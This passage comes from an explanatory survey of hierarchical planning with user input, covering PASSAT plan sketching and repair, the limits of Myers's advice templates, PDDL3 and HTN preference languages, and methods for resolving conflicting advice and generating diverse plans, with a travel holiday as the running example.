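Validity depends as much on the library as on the sketch. Many people have cycled from London to Edinburgh, and a sketch that includes the ride is invalid only because whoever wrote the library did not think of it. This problem was likely to be common in the domains that SRI had in mind for PASSAT. Myers and colleagues wrote that they designed it for applications too complex for anyone to capture all the relevant planning knowledge, such as special operations missions, disaster relief and the evacuation of civilians. In *PASSAT*, Myers, Tyson and colleagues (2002) built the system around methods that record standard operating procedures and previous cases. An experienced planner who sketches a new approach will often include steps that such a library does not cover. A sketch is most valuable in these cases because it adds knowledge that the software lacks.

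### Two ways for a sketch to fail

Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) dropped the assumption that sketches are valid. Their paper, *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, presents a formal framework and algorithms for interpreting and repairing sketches with violated applicability conditions or extraneous actions.

An applicability condition is a method's precondition, such as an airport at each end for the air method. A sketch violates such a condition when a method would account for a sketched task but does not apply in the situation. A planner normally discards a method as soon as its conditions fail. To find this problem, a program must instead match the task to the method first and then check the conditions, so that it can report which condition failed and where.

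An extraneous action is a sketched task that has no place in the plan. The bicycle ride is extraneous because no method contains it. A program could look for the largest parts of the sketch that have a completion and treat the remaining tasks as extraneous.

Under that definition, a task is extraneous only in relation to a goal. Attending conference sessions is extraneous if the trip is a holiday, but essential if its purpose is the conference. So a program that has inferred the wrong goal may report a sensible task as a mistake. A traveller who sees the report has a chance to correct the goal.

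There can also be a choice about which task to treat as extraneous. If someone sketches both a flight and a train ride from London to Edinburgh, each fits the outward journey, but the holiday method allows only one. Nothing in the library makes either preferable. The traveller may have changed their mind and forgotten to delete the flight, or written down two options to compare.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner queries ChatGPT for a method when it has a task but no way to carry it out. With an extraneous action, the user has supplied the action, and the missing information is which larger task it serves. A language model could probably suggest that a bicycle ride is a way of moving between cities, but the user already knows the answer, and asking them would avoid the risk of a wrong suggestion.

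### How a person and the software repair a sketch

Myers and colleagues have the software identify the problems in a sketch and possible repairs, while the person decides which repairs to make. PASSAT guides the user through this process until the detected problems are gone.

Suppose a traveller in London wants a holiday in St Andrews and sketches three tasks: fly from London to St Andrews, stay in St Andrews, and play a round of golf. St Andrews has no airport, and the travel library's holiday method does not mention golf. The repairs below follow from the library's structure and from changes that PASSAT let users make, such as overriding a constraint or dropping or adding a task.

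| Sketched task | Problem | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly from London to St Andrews | Violated applicability condition: the air method requires an airport at both ends | Go by land; take the holiday in Edinburgh; keep the flight and override the condition |
| Stay in St Andrews | None | None needed |
| Play a round of golf | Extraneous action: no method for a holiday includes it | Drop it; keep it as an extra task outside the method |

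Three repairs for the flight and two for the golf give six combinations. The traveller overrides the air method's condition and flies to Edinburgh airport, knowing that it is about an hour from St Andrews by road. The condition is too strict because it requires an airport in the town itself rather than near it. The method already has a subtask for getting from the airport into town, which would cover the drive. Going by land looks like the safest repair for the flight if judged from the library alone, because it keeps the destination and violates nothing.

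The traveller keeps the golf as well, since it is the reason for the trip. The planner has no information about this task, so it cannot detect a flight that lands after the tee time. By keeping the task, the traveller takes responsibility for fitting it in.

The planner can now fill in the airline, the hotel and the journey home. When it plans the journey home, it checks the air method's condition again. If the traveller overrode the condition only for the outward flight, the planner will reject the air method and may book an overnight bus instead. The plan would contain the whole repaired sketch, but the traveller would probably be unhappy with it.

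Researchers on plan repair more often deal with plans that fail during execution. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that an outside event or another agent's action can make a precondition false after the plan has started. It cites a 2006 study by Fox and colleagues, which showed that repairing a plan could produce a new one faster, and with fewer revisions, than planning again from scratch. Keeping revisions few is sensible when people have already committed to a working plan, but it is a poor guide for repairing a sketch. Dropping the golf would be a small change, but it would defeat the purpose of the holiday, and the software cannot determine that from the library. This is a strong argument for letting the person choose the repair.

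But making that choice takes time and attention. A sketch with ten problems and two repairs for each has 1,024 possible combinations of repairs, and a repair to one task can create or remove a problem in another. For instance, if the traveller moves the holiday to Edinburgh, a booking at a golf course in St Andrews may no longer make sense. Wolverton (2004), in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring*, warned that systems that leave most decisions to the user risk overwhelming them. He worked on ranking the decisions in PASSAT automatically, so users could see the important ones first. The ranking then influences the plan, because a tired user may stop before the end of the list.

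### What a short sketch leaves to the planner

Sketches are appealing because they are short. Myers and colleagues call sketching a natural and compact way to outline a plan. But someone else must decide each detail that the user omits. The two-task sketch of the Edinburgh trip took a few seconds to write and left 120 plans to choose from. If the planner makes that choice, it determines the hotel, the way home and possibly the purpose of the trip.

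A wrong purpose is the worst of these errors, because checking the plan against the sketch would not reveal it. If the traveller is going to the conference but the planner assumes a holiday, the plan still includes the train ride and the stay, so it complies with the sketch and violates no condition in the library. But it omits registration, and the hotel may be on the wrong side of the city. Advice carries a similar risk, but a user who gives advice has at least stated the goal.

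One of PASSAT's several protections is that the user chooses among expansions. This works well for the holiday and the conference because the difference shows at the top of the plan. It would work less well if two expansions differed in one condition several levels down, or if a sketch had fifty expansions.

Another protection is that PASSAT doesn't have to finish the plan. Myers and colleagues describe its expansions as least-commitment structures, which contain the sketch and its consequences and leave other decisions open. For the Edinburgh trip, the expansion would include an outward journey by land and a ticket, because the train ride implies both. The hotel and the journey home would go on PASSAT's list of outstanding tasks, where the traveller could decide them or ask the software to do so. The 1997 method, by contrast, continues to a final plan. Leaving decisions open gives the user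 the most control over them, but making those decisions can take much of the time that a short sketch saves.

PASSAT users could also avoid having the software guess the goal by sketching a solution for a specific task that still needed a plan. That task is then the goal, and the software only has to work out how the sketch fits under it. This use of sketching is narrower than the one Myers proposed in 1997, but safer, and the only extra work for the user is selecting a task. Bottom-up recognition remains useful for someone who knows a few steps they want but hasn't yet decided how to describe the whole.

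A user can correct the details of a finished plan by changing the advice. Myers reports that SRI added this ability to the Advisable Planner, which then made the fewest modifications needed and left the unaffected parts alone. Before that, any change of advice meant generating the whole plan again, with no guarantee of keeping the parts the user liked. A traveller who objects to the hotel can now rule it out and keep the rest of the trip. But travellers can correct only the decisions they notice, and they can't turn a holiday into a conference this way, because advice affects how the planner achieves a goal and cannot replace the goal.

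SRI built both methods. Myers applied a prototype of the 1997 planner to crisis action planning, and the 2003 framework had an implementation in which the user and the software refined a sketch together. This is good evidence that software can complete and repair sketches in a realistic domain, but much weaker evidence that military staff would write sketches from which the software could recover their intentions. To test that, someone would have to ask staff for a sketch, let the planner complete it, and ask them whether the result was the plan they had in mind.

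## What the advice language could and could not express

Myers's language lets people give advice only through two templates, one for the objects that fill a role and one for the approach to a task. These cover much of what a traveller might ask for, but some ordinary requests fit neither.

### Seven wishes for one holiday

| Wish | Example for the week in Edinburgh | Can role or method advice express it? |
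|---|---|---|
| A named object | Stay at the Caledonian | Yes, as role advice |
| A forbidden approach | Don't fly | Yes, as method advice |
| A limit on a count | Change trains no more than twice | No |
| An order in time | See the castle before the museum | Only if the library has a labelled method for that order |
| A trade-off | Pay more for comfort, up to a point | No |
| A condition | Go by train if the cities are less than 200 miles apart | Yes, if the condition concerns the task itself |
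| A reason | Don't fly, because of the emissions | Only the instruction, without the reason |

The templates cannot express a count because they test one part of the plan at a time. A traveller may find every train in a journey acceptable and object only to the number of trains. The planner can check Myers's rule against layovers of more than 90 minutes one layover at a time, because the rule limits the length of each layover rather than their number.

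PASSAT accepted advice that the original templates could not express. For a special operations mission, Myers and colleagues give the example "Don't use more than 3 landing zones", a rule that no single landing zone can break. Their other example, that every landing zone should be less than a mile from the hostage site, does fit role advice if the library records the distances. With only the original templates, an officer with ten possible landing zones could keep to the three-zone limit by forbidding seven of them by name. But the officer would have to choose one of 120 possible sets of three before knowing which sets allowed a workable plan.

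Whether advice can express order in time depends on the method library. If the library has one sightseeing method that starts with the castle and another that starts with the museum, each labelled with its own feature, method advice can choose between them. The library's author can make many other wishes expressible by writing and labelling a method for each, but must foresee them. Six sights can be visited in 720 orders, which is too many to write a method for each.

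A trade-off between cost and comfort is harder to express, even though the domain metatheory has measures for both. The travel metatheory ranks a hotel above a motel and a motel above a campsite for comfort, and reverses the order for affordability. In 2000, Myers wrote that measures could support more advanced forms of advice but that she had not explored this. Rankings alone would not have been enough, because a traveller deciding whether the Ritz is worth the extra money needs to compare amounts. Her five-step affordability scale rates the Ritz Extravagant and Motel 6 Cheap, which only puts them in order. Myers mentions that a more general model could use continuous values such as price, but the traveller would still have to tell the planner how much money a given improvement in comfort was worth, and neither template can express that.

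The templates handle many conditions well, because the context activity is itself a condition. They don't handle conditions that link two parts of the plan, such as "if we fly home, take a hotel near the airport". The smallest part of the plan that contains both the hotel and the flight is the whole holiday, and the features in a context activity describe only the task at the top. The traveller therefore has no direct way to refer to a holiday that ends with a flight.

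Leaving out reasons matters when the planner has to find an alternative. One traveller may forbid flying out of fear and another to reduce emissions, but both would give the same advice. If the planner then hires a car for one person to drive from London, the first traveller may be content, while the second may think it defeats the purpose. The second traveller has to rule out each unwelcome substitute separately, because the planner cannot work out what those substitutes have in common.

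### Constraints on what happens along the way

Later researchers designed languages that can express several of the wishes the advice language could not. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the most widely used planning language and the standard in planning competitions. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes an extension of PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition. In PDDL3, a user can constrain the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through, as well as its final state. A state is everything that is true at one moment, such as where the traveller is and which sights they have seen.

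To see the castle before the museum, the traveller could write:

```
(preference castle-first
  (sometime-before (visited museum) (visited castle)))
```

The word `preference` makes this a soft constraint, which a plan may break for a penalty. The operator `sometime-before` requires that, whenever its first condition is true, its second was true in some earlier state. The museum therefore comes first in the formula, although the traveller wants to see it second. Copying the order of the English sentence would reverse the constraint. A plan that includes neither sight also satisfies the formula, just as a plan satisfies advice whose context never arises.

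PDDL3 has other operators for conditions that must hold always, at some point, or by a deadline. Another operator, `at-most-once`, allows a condition to be true for only one continuous period, so a user can ask that a truck visit each market no more than once. To limit a journey to two changes of train, the traveller needs a number in the domain description that goes up with each change. The constraint `(always (<= (changes) 2))` then keeps that number from exceeding two.

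Users express trade-offs in a formula called the metric, which gives each plan a score. Suppose a first-class ticket costs £130 and a standard one £80, and only first class satisfies the traveller's preference for comfort. The traveller could ask the planner to minimize the fare plus a penalty of 40 points if the plan breaks that preference. First class then scores 130 and standard class 120, so the planner chooses the standard ticket. With a penalty of 60, standard class scores 140 and the planner chooses first class. The penalty is the most the traveller would pay for comfort, and the choice changes at £50, the difference between the fares. Few people know such a figure in advance, although many could easily choose between the two tickets.

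Gerevini and Long acknowledge that weights with the intended effect can be hard to find. For example, if a preference should take priority over saving time, its penalty must exceed any possible saving, and the user may not know how large that is. They suggest adding 1 − 1/*t* to the penalty, where *t* is the plan's total time. This term stays below 1, so a penalty of 1 for breaking the preference should always outweigh it.

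Even this formula works only if every plan lasts at least one unit of time, which a traveller might easily overlook. If the unit is a day, a half-day plan that breaks the preference scores 1 + (1 − 2) = 0, while a two-day plan that satisfies it scores 0.5, so the planner chooses the half-day plan.

The position of the word `preference` can also change a plan's score. Gerevini and Long show two ways to write that every tourist should visit Paris. If `preference` comes before "for every tourist", the plan incurs a single penalty if any tourists miss Paris, however many there are. If it comes after, the plan incurs one penalty for each tourist who misses Paris.

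PDDL3 is weaker than Myers's language in one respect, because its constraints describe states but not the actions and tasks that lead to them. To forbid flying, a user would have to forbid a state that only a flight produces, such as being on board an aircraft. This workaround fails for a commander who wants a brigade to move as part of a deterrence mission, and not as a show of force, if the two plans pass through the same states. Method advice can distinguish the plans because it refers to how the planner arrived at the movement.

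Gerevini and Long saw the value of referring to actions but left this out of the language. They also left more complex preferences, including conditional ones, for later, though users can write some conditions with the language's ordinary "if … then". The language does not measure how badly a plan breaks a constraint, so arriving ten minutes late counts the same as arriving ten hours late. They also left out a proposed operator that would have let a tourist ask for at least two days in each city. They omitted some operators partly to spare competitors extra work, and they valued a numerical metric because it ranked plans unambiguously. These aims were sensible for a competition between programs, which did not need a language that travellers would find easy to use.

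### Preferences about how the planner does a task

Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2009), in *HTN Planning with Preferences*, brought the two approaches together. They added three constructs to PDDL3, so that a preference could refer to an action's occurrence and to the start or end of a task or method. One of their examples concerns the order of bookings:

```
(preference p4
  (sometime-after (terminate (arrange-trans))
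                  (initiate (arrange-acc))))
```

Sohrabi and colleagues explain the formula as requiring the traveller to finish arranging transport before starting to arrange accommodation. That is right for a trip with one stay. But `sometime-after`, as Gerevini and Long define it, requires only that the second condition hold at some point once the first has held. Suppose a traveller who is staying in York and then Edinburgh books York before the transport and Edinburgh after it. The plan satisfies the formula as printed, although the traveller booked York too early. Sohrabi and colleagues left out many parameters for simplicity, and a fuller formula could handle this case, but the traveller would have to notice that it was needed.

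The extended language covers most of the seven wishes. It can express the trade-offs and orderings of PDDL3, forbidden approaches, and conditional wishes such as travelling by rail when the origin is close to the destination. A user can also insist that something happen. Advice to use a certain airline for flights has no effect on a plan without flights, whereas a preference for booking a flight at some point counts against such a plan. But the user has to decide for every wish whether it should hold always, at some point, or after something else.

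Sohrabi and colleagues considered writing preferences into the methods but decided against it, for reasons close to Myers's. They wanted many users to share one library while keeping individual preferences. They also wanted a preference to depend on the larger task, which Myers's context activity also allows. For example, a traveller may want to pay for a hired car with American Express, because the card includes collision cover, and for a flight with a Visa card that earns travel points. Paying is the same action in both cases, and only the larger task differs. The English description gives the reasons for choosing each card, but the formal language cannot express them either.

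Myers's labels let users state a preference for a whole category of methods. The single feature Public covers every public transport method, including a tram method added later. In Sohrabi and colleagues' later language, a preference about methods refers to them by name, such as `by-rail-trans`, so a traveller who wanted public transport would have to list each one. Researchers could combine features with temporal operators to give users the advantages of both languages. As the languages stand, users of Sohrabi and colleagues' need to know more logic and more about the method library than users of Myers's.

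Sohrabi and colleagues also tested whether a planner could handle many preferences at once. Their planner, HTNPLAN-P, finds one plan and then keeps looking for better ones, discarding any partial plan that cannot beat the best so far. They automatically generated 41 travel problems, one of which had 134 preferences, with 54 conflicts over the choice of transport. With its stronger search strategy, HTNPLAN-P matched or beat every other planner's plan on 37 of the problems. HPLAN-P and SGPlan5 had done best in the preference tracks of the 2006 competition, but here HPLAN-P matched or beat the other planners on 17 problems and SGPlan5 on one.

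Those results show that software can search well under many weighted preferences. They are weaker evidence for the new constructs, which Sohrabi and colleagues tested on 18 further problems, comparing only two settings of their own planner. A program wrote the preferences, so the tests don't show whether a person could have correctly expressed what they wanted in 134 formulas.

With the soft enforcement that Myers introduced in 2000, users can give conflicting advice, and the planner disregards some of it. Sohrabi and colleagues, comparing their work with hers, write that her preferences are limited to consistent combinations of advice, but this is true only of the advice a plan can satisfy. The more important difference between the two approaches is that Myers's users could not use weights to indicate which advice mattered most.

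### Why no advice can add a bicycle

If the library has no method for cycling, a traveller cannot get a cycling holiday by advising one. Under strict enforcement, the planner returns a legal plan that satisfies every piece of advice, so advice can only rule plans out. Soft enforcement and the weighted preferences of the later languages change which legal plan the planner prefers. A richer language therefore lets users choose more precisely among the same plans.

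How much this matters depends on the library. Most travellers would probably be satisfied with a good choice among the 360 holiday plans, unlike the staff who wanted to write new operators for SOCAP.

The limit is partly due to the HTN planning rule that every action in a plan must come from some method. Some hierarchical planners relax this rule. At a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), Chan, Roberts and Nau presented a planner that uses methods where it has them and otherwise searches among all the actions possible in the current state. Such a planner could include a bicycle ride that no method mentions, but someone would still have to describe the ride as an action, with its preconditions and effects.

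The alternative is to extend the library. PASSAT's users could override its constraints and add tasks, and Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner queries ChatGPT for a missing method. Puerta-Merino and colleagues, in another paper at the 2025 workshop, propose a general framework for modelling HTN domains with language models. These approaches could let a traveller cycle to Edinburgh, but a new method would need the kind of checks that Desimone's team described for new operators.

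### How hard it is to change a plan on request

People often discover what they want only when they see a plan. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone planning a three-course meal who rejects a cream sauce. The planner could propose a béchamel, which keeps the new plan close to the old one, or a sauce made with stock. Making the stock would delay the meal, so the cook would have to interrupt the cooking to buy some at the shop. If the person asks only to replace the cream sauce with a stock sauce, the planner must also add the trip to the shop, or the plan will fail.

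Such requests are harder than they look. Behnke and colleagues note that a hierarchical planner can describe more complex behaviour than a non-hierarchical one, but that this makes plans harder to find or change. Behnke has also shown that even checking whether a changed plan solves an HTN problem is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every problem of this class, and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the plan. Checking is hard because a plan may be a list of actions without the tree of tasks above them. The program has to find methods that would produce exactly those actions, and each action may fit in several places, as it can in a sketch.

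Making the requested change ranges from NP-complete to undecidable, depending on the request and the kind of library. If a problem is undecidable, no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Unrestricted HTN planning is undecidable because methods can lead back to the same kind of task and the subtasks of different methods can interleave. There may be no limit to the size of the tree the planner has to consider. Even the travel library has a method that leads back to the same kind of task, since getting to the airport is itself a move.

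Myers's algorithm for the Advisable Planner is complete, but if no plan satisfies the advice and the library is unrestricted, it may search forever. The user then sees no error message and has to decide when to give up and change the advice.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary requests can be much easier. Behnke's own planner translates the problem into propositional logic, for which fast solvers exist. It can change a plan to satisfy any request in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic behind PDDL3's operators. Researchers can also restrict the language. At the 2025 workshop, Lauer, Zhang and colleagues presented a formalism that combines task networks whose tasks have no fixed order with numerical and logical constraints. It is PSPACE-complete, like basic classical planning, so a program can always settle the question in principle. Such work could help with numerical constraints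 like a limit on the number of landing zones.

### Advice in ordinary English

Few travellers would learn LTL to book a holiday, and SRI tried natural language early on. In 1997, a Stanford student, M. A. Mayer, wrote an honours thesis on a natural language interface for the Advisable Planner, and Myers credits it for the travel metatheory in her examples. The interface could therefore draw on labels already close to ordinary words, such as Air and Carrier. Myers gives no figures for how often the interface interpreted advice correctly, and her English examples are tidier than most speech.

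Behnke and colleagues show why translation is difficult even when the software recognizes every word. A person who asks for a plan "without the cream sauce" may dislike cream sauces in general or may just not want one tonight. Because advice in Myers's system lasts for one session, the system would in effect apply the second reading. Behnke and colleagues also point out that a system limited to LTL will treat every request as a hard constraint, even those the user meant as mild preferences.

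Large language models can turn free text into a formula without a grammar written specifically for travel or air campaigns, so they can accept many more ways of phrasing a request. But they still have to choose among readings, and a wrong choice can produce a valid formula. Each request below has at least two readings that the languages described above can express.

| Request | One reading | Another reading | Plan that satisfies only one |
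|---|---|---|---|
| "Go by train" | At least one journey is by train | Every journey is by train | Train out, ship home |
| "See the castle before the museum" | Don't visit the museum until after the castle | Visit both, the castle first | A week on the beach |
| "Don't fly" | Never fly | Fly only if there is no other way | A flight during a rail strike |
| "Stay in a quiet hotel" | Every night | The night before the journey home | A noisy hotel until the last night |

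A syntax checker would accept all eight readings. The ambiguity also makes accuracy hard to measure, because comparing a model's formula with a reference formula is only a fair test if the reference's writer chose the reading that the user had in mind. For "go by train", a model's formulas could match the reference every time and still lead to plans in which many travellers return by ship.

Other requests are vague as well as ambiguous. Behnke and colleagues mention a cook who wants "a tasty menu", and a traveller may want a holiday that feels unhurried. A language model could translate "unhurried" into a limit of two sights a day and no trains before 10 a.m. The planner could then follow these constraints exactly, but the traveller never asked for them and may not know they exist. The plan would exclude a 9.30 train to a third sight even if the traveller would happily have taken it.

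Asking the user many questions before planning starts would resolve some of this, but Behnke and colleagues argue against it because people expect to see progress and may give up, and because they often have no settled preferences to report. They favour showing the user all or part of a plan and letting them object, so that the user judges an example rather than a formula. A traveller who sees a ship in the plan for the journey home will know at once that the planner has misinterpreted "go by train", and can correct it before buying a ticket.

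## Computer experiments with conflicting advice and deliberately different plans

Travellers can object to a ship in their plan only if the planner returns a plan, and under strict enforcement it returns none when pieces of advice conflict. Suppose that the shipping companies between London and Edinburgh stop selling single tickets and offer only a package, with a cabin each way and a room in a four-star hotel. A traveller gives the planner three pieces of advice:

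- travel out by ship;
- stay in a three-star ensuite hotel;
- travel home by train.

The package fixes both the hotel and the journey home, so no plan satisfies all three pieces of advice. If the numbers are otherwise as before, the library still allows 161 plans, of which only the package includes a ship. The package satisfies only the advice about the ship. Twelve of the other plans satisfy the advice about both the hotel and the journey home, because there are four ways out, one suitable way back and three suitable hotels.

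### Two ways to give up some of the advice

In *Planning with Conflicting Advice*, Myers introduced two methods for such cases. One is soft enforcement, in which the planner prefers choices that are consistent with the advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. If the planner settles the journey out first, it plans the holiday roughly as follows:

1. The advice favours a ship for the journey out, so the planner chooses the package over flights, trains and buses.
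2. The planner would prefer a three-star hotel, but the package comes with a four-star room, so it disregards the advice about the hotel.
3. The package also includes the voyage home, so the planner disregards the advice about the train.

The planner reaches a plan without undoing any choices, but the plan satisfies only one piece of advice, although other plans satisfy two. Myers likewise describes the method as generating solutions quickly but giving suboptimal results.

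If the planner had chosen the hotel first, it would have picked one with three stars. That would have ruled out the package, and the planner would have satisfied the advice about the hotel and the train. So the order of the planner's decisions can determine which advice it follows, and the traveller has no reason to know that order.

Myers's other method, local maxima search, moves through subsets of the advice and uses strict enforcement to find out which of them the planner can satisfy. The name suggests a search for subsets that work but stop working if the user adds any other piece of advice. A simple version starts with one piece and tries to add the others:

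| Run | Advice enforced strictly | Result | Most advice satisfied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ship out | The package | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | Ship out, three-star hotel | No plan | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | Ship out, train home | No plan | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Three-star hotel | A plan without a ship | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | Three-star hotel, train home | A plan without a ship | 2 of 3 |

After run 3, the search has reached a local maximum, where it can't add anything to the advice about the ship even though a different, larger set of advice can be satisfied. A traveller who stops the search there gets the package, but waiting for two more runs gives a plan that satisfies more advice. Myers likewise writes that the search gives better results with more time. The search doesn't need to try all three pieces of advice together, because a plan that satisfied all three would also have satisfied the pair that failed in run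 2.

That shortcut matters because the number of subsets doubles with each piece of advice. Three pieces have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Each run is also a planning problem, and failed runs are likely to be slow because the planner can stop as soon as it finds a plan but must try every alternative before concluding that there is none. With an unrestricted library it may never finish, so each run needs a time limit, and the search may then reject a subset that the planner could have satisfied.

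Myers's experiments illustrate how the two methods trade computation time for advice satisfaction. Computer experiments are well suited to studying this because they can measure how long each method takes and check whether a plan follows the advice. But they need a score for advice satisfaction, and the obvious one, the number of pieces of advice satisfied, can be misleading. For example, an air campaign with no patrols over airfields would still earn a point for the advice to use F-15Cs for those patrols.

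### Who decides which advice to drop

Counting also treats every piece of advice as equally important. Suppose the traveller chose Edinburgh because they wanted a sea voyage. The plan from run 5 satisfies more of their advice but leaves out the voyage. They would rather have the package, which soft enforcement happened to find. In both methods the software chooses which advice to drop, and it has no information about which advice matters most to the traveller.

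A traveller who knew which advice the planner had dropped could change the advice and try again. The highlighting in SRI's air campaign prototype wouldn't be enough for this, because if nothing is highlighted for the advice about the hotel, either the plan has no hotel or the planner has disregarded the advice. The traveller needs a list of the dropped advice, preferably with reasons.

Local maxima search produces some of those reasons as a by-product. Runs 2 and 3 show that the ship conflicts separately with the hotel and with the train, so the traveller can work out that giving up the ship resolves both conflicts, while giving up only the hotel leaves the conflict with the train. Soft enforcement drops advice at the first obstacle, so it can report what it dropped but not which other combinations would have worked. Researchers have since tested explanations of such conflicts on users.

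Another remedy is to let users give weights to their advice. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, did this for software agents, programs that keep choosing actions as circumstances change. In their simulation of disaster relief, each agent controlled a truck or a helicopter, and a human supervisor gave the agents policies about which tasks to take on and how to do them. When policies conflicted, an agent scored each option *p* by their weights:

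score(*p*) = total weight of the policies that *p* satisfies − total weight of the policies that *p* violates

Suppose the Edinburgh traveller gives the ship a weight of 5 and the other two wishes a weight of 1 each. The package scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, while a plan with the right hotel and the train scores 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Since every option either satisfies or violates each policy, adding up only the satisfied weights would produce the same ranking, with scores of 5 and 2.

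Unlike a holiday planner, agents also faced conflicts between new tasks and the ones they were already doing. One policy told them to take on medical emergencies that affected more than five people. An agent whose vehicle was busy could not start on such an emergency, but the policy also ruled out ignoring it, so a simple filter would have left the agent with no response. Myers and Morley therefore let agents create new options that freed the vehicle by delaying or ending its current task. An agent considered such an option only if the current task was not nearly complete, the new task had at least equal priority, and a policy recommended the option.

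These conditions were fixed in advance. Myers and Morley also considered asking the supervisor each time, which would be more flexible, but warned that frequent conflicts would burden the supervisor with decisions. They planned to replace the fixed conditions with policies the supervisor could set, so that the agents would handle routine conflicts and refer only the rest to the supervisor. They report no measurements of how well any of this worked.

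### Several plans to choose from

Weights help only users who know what weights to give. A traveller who can't say how much the voyage matters may still find it easy to choose between two finished plans, one with the ship and one with the better-suited hotel. In 1999, Myers and Lee had worked on generating such choices. They aimed for sets of two to five plans because users generally consider only a few options at a time.

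A planner can produce different plans by making its decisions at random, but two random plans may differ only in which of two identical taxis takes the traveller to the station. Users can steer the planner towards each new option, though they then have to stay closely involved. A program could instead keep generating plans until some scored differently enough on a set of criteria, but generating many complex plans takes time, and useful criteria are hard to define.

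Myers and Lee used the measures in the domain metatheory, such as comfort and affordability. Their method has four steps:

1. The user asks for *n* plans and can choose the measures on which they should vary.
2. The program puts the values of each measure in order on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into *n* equal intervals.
3. It creates *n* bias sets, each with one interval from every measure. It assigns the intervals at random, but uses each interval only once.
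4. The planner makes one plan for each bias set, and ranks its options at each decision by how well they fit the set.

An option scores 1 for each measure on which its value lies inside the interval. If the value lies outside, the option loses points equal to the value's distance from the interval. A measure that doesn't apply to an option adds nothing. The planner tries the option with the highest total first and breaks ties at random.

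For accommodation, the travel metatheory ranks comfort and affordability in opposite orders. If the values are evenly spaced, a campsite has a comfort of 0 and an affordability of 1, a motel has 0.5 for both, and a hotel has a comfort of 1 and an affordability of 0. For three plans, the program divides each scale into thirds. One possible assignment gives these scores:

| Bias set | Affordability interval | Comfort interval | Campsite | Motel | Hotel |
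|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and basic | 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 | **2** | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| In between | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | −0.67 | **2** | −0.67 |
| Expensive and comfortable | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 1 | −1.33 | −0.33 | **2** |

For example, the motel misses each of the two intervals in the top row by one sixth, so it scores −1/6 − 1/6 = −0.33. The traveller gets one plan with a campsite, one with a motel and one with a hotel.

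A low score doesn't rule an option out. If the campsites close for the winter, the planner making the cheap plan tries a motel next, and then a hotel. So a bias, unlike strict enforcement, never prevents the planner from finding a plan. Users can still insist on some things and let others vary. Myers and Lee give the example of someone who wants to see a range of costs and travel times but will only go by aeroplane.

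The random assignment in step 3 can give two plans the same kind of accommodation. There are six ways to pair the affordability intervals with the comfort intervals, and only the pairing in the table guarantees all three kinds. In four of the other five, with these scores, the planner chooses a motel for two of the three plans. For instance, it might look for high affordability and middling comfort in one plan, then middling affordability and low comfort in another, and the motel is the closest match both times.

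Myers and Lee chose random assignment to avoid problems from correlations between measures. They note that comfort and affordability are strongly inversely correlated, and suggest that a more sophisticated method could use such knowledge. In *Domain Metatheories*, Myers mentions a simple way to do this for two plans, by pairing high affordability with low comfort in one set and low affordability with high comfort in the other. That would suit this example better than random assignment.

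### Measuring how different the plans are

To test the method, Myers and Lee compared it with random decisions in SIPE-2. The planner put together business and pleasure trips, with plans of 2 to 14 actions that covered itineraries, schedules, accommodation, modes of travel and carriers. Myers and Lee then placed each plan in a space with three dimensions: its cost in dollars, its time in hours and the distance travelled in kilometres. They scaled each of these to run from 0 to 1 and defined the difference between two plans as the straight-line distance between their points:

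Dist(*P*₁, *P*₂) = √(Σ (*E*ᵢ(*P*₁) − *E*ᵢ(*P*₂))²)

Here *E*ᵢ(*P*) is the score of plan *P* on criterion *i*. Suppose a bus trip with camping scores 0.1 for cost, 0.7 for time and 0.3 for distance, and a flight with a hotel scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The difference between them is √(0.36 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.72, and the greatest possible difference is √3, or 1.73. Myers and Lee give 0.58 as the mean distance between points in the space, but they get this by combining the average difference on each criterion. The mean for points scattered evenly through a cube is about 0.66. The error doesn't affect their comparison of the methods.

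They judged each set of plans in two ways. Dispersion is the average difference between the plans in the set. Proximity is the average distance from a point anywhere in the space to the nearest plan, so lower is better. Improving one can worsen the other. With a single criterion, for example, two plans at 0 and 1 have a dispersion of 1 and a proximity of 0.25. Moving them to 0.25 and 0.75 halves both figures. The extreme plans show a user the limits of what is possible, while the moderate ones are more likely to include something close to what the user wants.

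Myers and Lee tried three combinations of measures: affordability with time efficiency, affordability with comfort, and all three together. For each combination, and for random decisions, they generated 100 sets of every size from two to nine plans, or 3,200 sets. For sets of two to six plans, the biased sets had higher dispersion and lower proximity than the random ones. With more plans the advantage faded, though the biased sets were no worse. Generating biases took almost no computation, since the planner only had to find the highest-ranked option at each decision.

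The results also varied much less from one biased set to another. Myers and Lee consider this more important than the better averages, and they are right, because a user who asks for three plans sees only one set. Random decisions may produce a good range of plans on average but still give that user three similar trips.

The test somewhat favours the method, because a program that deliberately varies affordability should produce plans that vary in cost, which was one of the three criteria. Myers and Lee acknowledge the strong correlation between affordability and cost, but regard such links as natural, since biases ought to relate to what users care about. That is reasonable for cost, but comfort was not a criterion, so two trips with the same cost, time and distance would count as identical even if one traveller slept in a tent and the other in a luxury hotel.

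Plans can also differ widely without being useful. If the random assignment puts low affordability and low time efficiency in the same bias set, the planner will look for a trip that is both expensive and slow. Such a trip may lie far from the others and raise the dispersion, but few travellers would want it unless it had some other attraction, such as a cruise. Myers and Lee measured how much of the space their plans covered, but did not ask travellers whether they would consider any of the plans.

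### Showing the user what differs

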